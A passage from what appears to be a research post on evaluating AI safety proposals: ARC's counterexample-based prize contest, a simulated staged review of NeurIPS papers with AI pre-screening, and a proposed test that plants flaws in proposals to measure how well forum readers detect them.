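The contest worked the same way. Entrants proposed training methods, and ARC's researchers tried to describe a plausible case in which each method would fail. One such case was enough to defeat a method, whatever its strengths. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. No proposal solved the problem, and ARC published counterexamples to the main types of method.

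This keeps praise from canceling out a fatal flaw, as it can in a score that adds up strengths and weaknesses. A counterexample is also easier to check than a general complaint, because readers can follow a specific story and look for the step that doesn't work. The contest shows that people can criticize conceptual proposals this way even before anyone can test them by experiment.

ARC's contest doesn't show how reliable the verdicts were, because ARC wrote the problem, found the counterexamples and chose the winners, and no second panel judged the same entries. ARC awarded prizes for ideas it found valuable, so a prize didn't mean that the method would work. ARC also set a deliberately strict standard, rejecting methods that could fail in some plausible case even if they might work in most real systems.

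The contest mainly rewarded people who built methods. A forum could instead pay critics for each valid counterexample. It would need judges to decide which counterexamples are valid, and payment would attract weak objections as well as strong ones. At ARC's rates, this would cost about $1,400 for every proposal received.

### Staged review of large numbers of papers

Large venues are running out of time for careful criticism. NeurIPS received 30,709 papers in 2026, and Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing them took 184,000 hours. They propose a system that would direct most of this time to the papers that need it, but so far they have tested it only in simulation.

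1. An AI system checks each paper for clarity and basic errors, and turns back a fifth.
2. For the rest, the AI drafts a short summary in a fixed format, which the authors correct. One author of each paper sorts other people's summaries in sets of ten, until each paper has a place in twenty sets.
3. Three people read each of the top 30% in full, check that the paper delivers what its summary claims, and help decide the final order.

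The researchers matched their model of ordinary reviewing to the two NeurIPS experiments. In the simulation, the new system takes 3.4 hours of expert time per paper instead of 6. It accepts 95.5% of the papers whose quality ranks between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% today. A second run would accept about 73% of the papers accepted in the first, instead of half.

These figures depend on how well people can judge a paper from a summary, which nobody has measured. If sorting summaries is three times as noisy as a full review, the system still accepts 85.8% of those strong papers. If the readers of a paper share some of their errors, it accepts 81.5%. In both cases the advantage over today's system is smaller but remains.

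Quality here means the opinion that readers share, as in the same researchers' study of ICLR. They also simulated readers who share a liking for polished presentation. Today's system then became more reliable, with a second run accepting 56% of the same papers, but less valid, accepting only 66% of the strong papers instead of 75%.

For safety proposals, the summary stage is the most worrying. A summary of alignment midtraining would describe a sensible idea and good results in chat tests, but not the failure that Baines and colleagues found, which even a full reading might not reveal. The reviewers who check the finalists could catch some flaws, but the simulation leaves out this check. Papers that fail at the summary stage also get only an AI report and a rough rank, with no written review, which would be a serious loss on a site that exists to collect critiques.

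Under the proposal, a random 5% of the papers that the AI rejects would still go on to the next stage, to estimate how many good ones it is rejecting. This check would be useful at any size. A safety forum could do the same by fully reviewing a few randomly chosen proposals from the bottom of its list and a few from the top.

### A test that a safety forum could run

A forum can find out which of these changes it needs by deliberately adding flaws to proposals and tracking what happens to those flaws. One version of this test would use 30 unpublished proposals and 80 readers.

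1. Specialists write a second version of each proposal with one serious flaw. In a debate proposal, for example, they might remove the condition about human judges. Other specialists confirm that the flaw is serious and look for natural flaws in the original.
2. The organisers randomly divide the readers into two panels of 40 that have no contact with each other. They also divide the proposals at random. Both panels see the flawed version of ten proposals and the clean version of another ten. For the last ten, one panel sees the flawed version and the other the clean one, with five each way.
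3. Half of each panel sees running vote totals and the other half doesn't. Everyone sees the proposals in random order. Each half sees only its own critiques and votes, so the test produces four separate rankings.
4. Each person reads six proposals, writes critiques and votes on other people's. Every proposal then has about four readers in each half of each panel.
5. For each planted flaw, the organisers record whether anyone reported it, whether that critique ended with more upvotes than downvotes, and where the proposal ranked.

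At an hour per proposal, the readers would spend 480 hours, not counting the specialists' time. This is a lot for a small site but not for a large forum such as LessWrong, where 135 people cast at least six votes in the latest Review.

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Flaws reported against flaws planted | The detection rate |
| Upvotes for correct critiques against upvotes for mistaken ones | Whether voters can recognise a real flaw when somebody points it out |
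| Ranks of flawed versions against ranks of clean ones | Whether flaws affect the ranking |
| The two panels' rankings of the 20 proposals that both saw in the same version | Reliability |
| Readers who saw totals against readers who didn't | The effect of herding |

The right remedy would depend on the results. If a panel sees 15 flawed proposals and reports only three of the flaws, the forum needs checklists, specialists or prizes, and a new voting rule would achieve little. If the panel reports 12 and upvotes most of those critiques, but the flawed proposals still rank as high as the clean ones, the scoring rule is at fault. Lemons, or a rule that no amount of praise can cancel a confirmed fatal flaw, would be worth trying next.

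If early votes sway later readers (herding), the two halves that saw totals should agree with each other less than the two that didn't, because each half would favour whichever critiques happened to get early votes. If the halves that saw totals agree just as much and upvote more of the correct critiques, the forum should keep its totals visible. The organisers could also collect each reader's private list of flaws before anyone sees the critiques, then compare the lists using capture–recapture to estimate how many natural flaws remain undetected.

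The test would detect only large effects. It has 20 different planted flaws, so a measured detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. A forum would need to repeat the test before choosing between two similar rules.

Readers who realise that flaws were planted could spoil the test by looking harder, as some BMJ reviewers did. The proposals should be unpublished, because anyone who finds the original online can compare the two versions. An AI system may also notice that a paragraph doesn't fit the rest. The organisers could follow Leopold's example and tell readers only that a test might come within the year. Afterwards, they should ask who suspected a planted flaw and repeat the analysis without those people. They also need to tell everyone which flaws they planted, so that nobody builds on a sabotaged proposal.

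People are more likely to game a test if the results affect their standing. *Scaling Human Effort in Idea Screening and Content Evaluation* describes weighting evaluators by how well their past ratings matched a client's final choices. A forum could similarly replace karma with a record of who finds planted flaws. But readers would then have a reason to search for signs of editing, share answers or report every possible objection in the hope of finding a planted flaw. Subtracting points for false reports would discourage this indiscriminate reporting, as long as specialists first check whether unexpected reports describe real flaws.

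Somebody must already understand a flaw in order to plant it. To include flaws the field doesn't yet understand, a forum could work with researchers who are about to stress-test a proposal, as Baines and colleagues stress-tested midtraining. Readers would vote before the experiment finishes, and the researchers would publish the result after voting closes. Readers couldn't recognise a flaw as planted, and nobody could leak the result before the experiment produced it.
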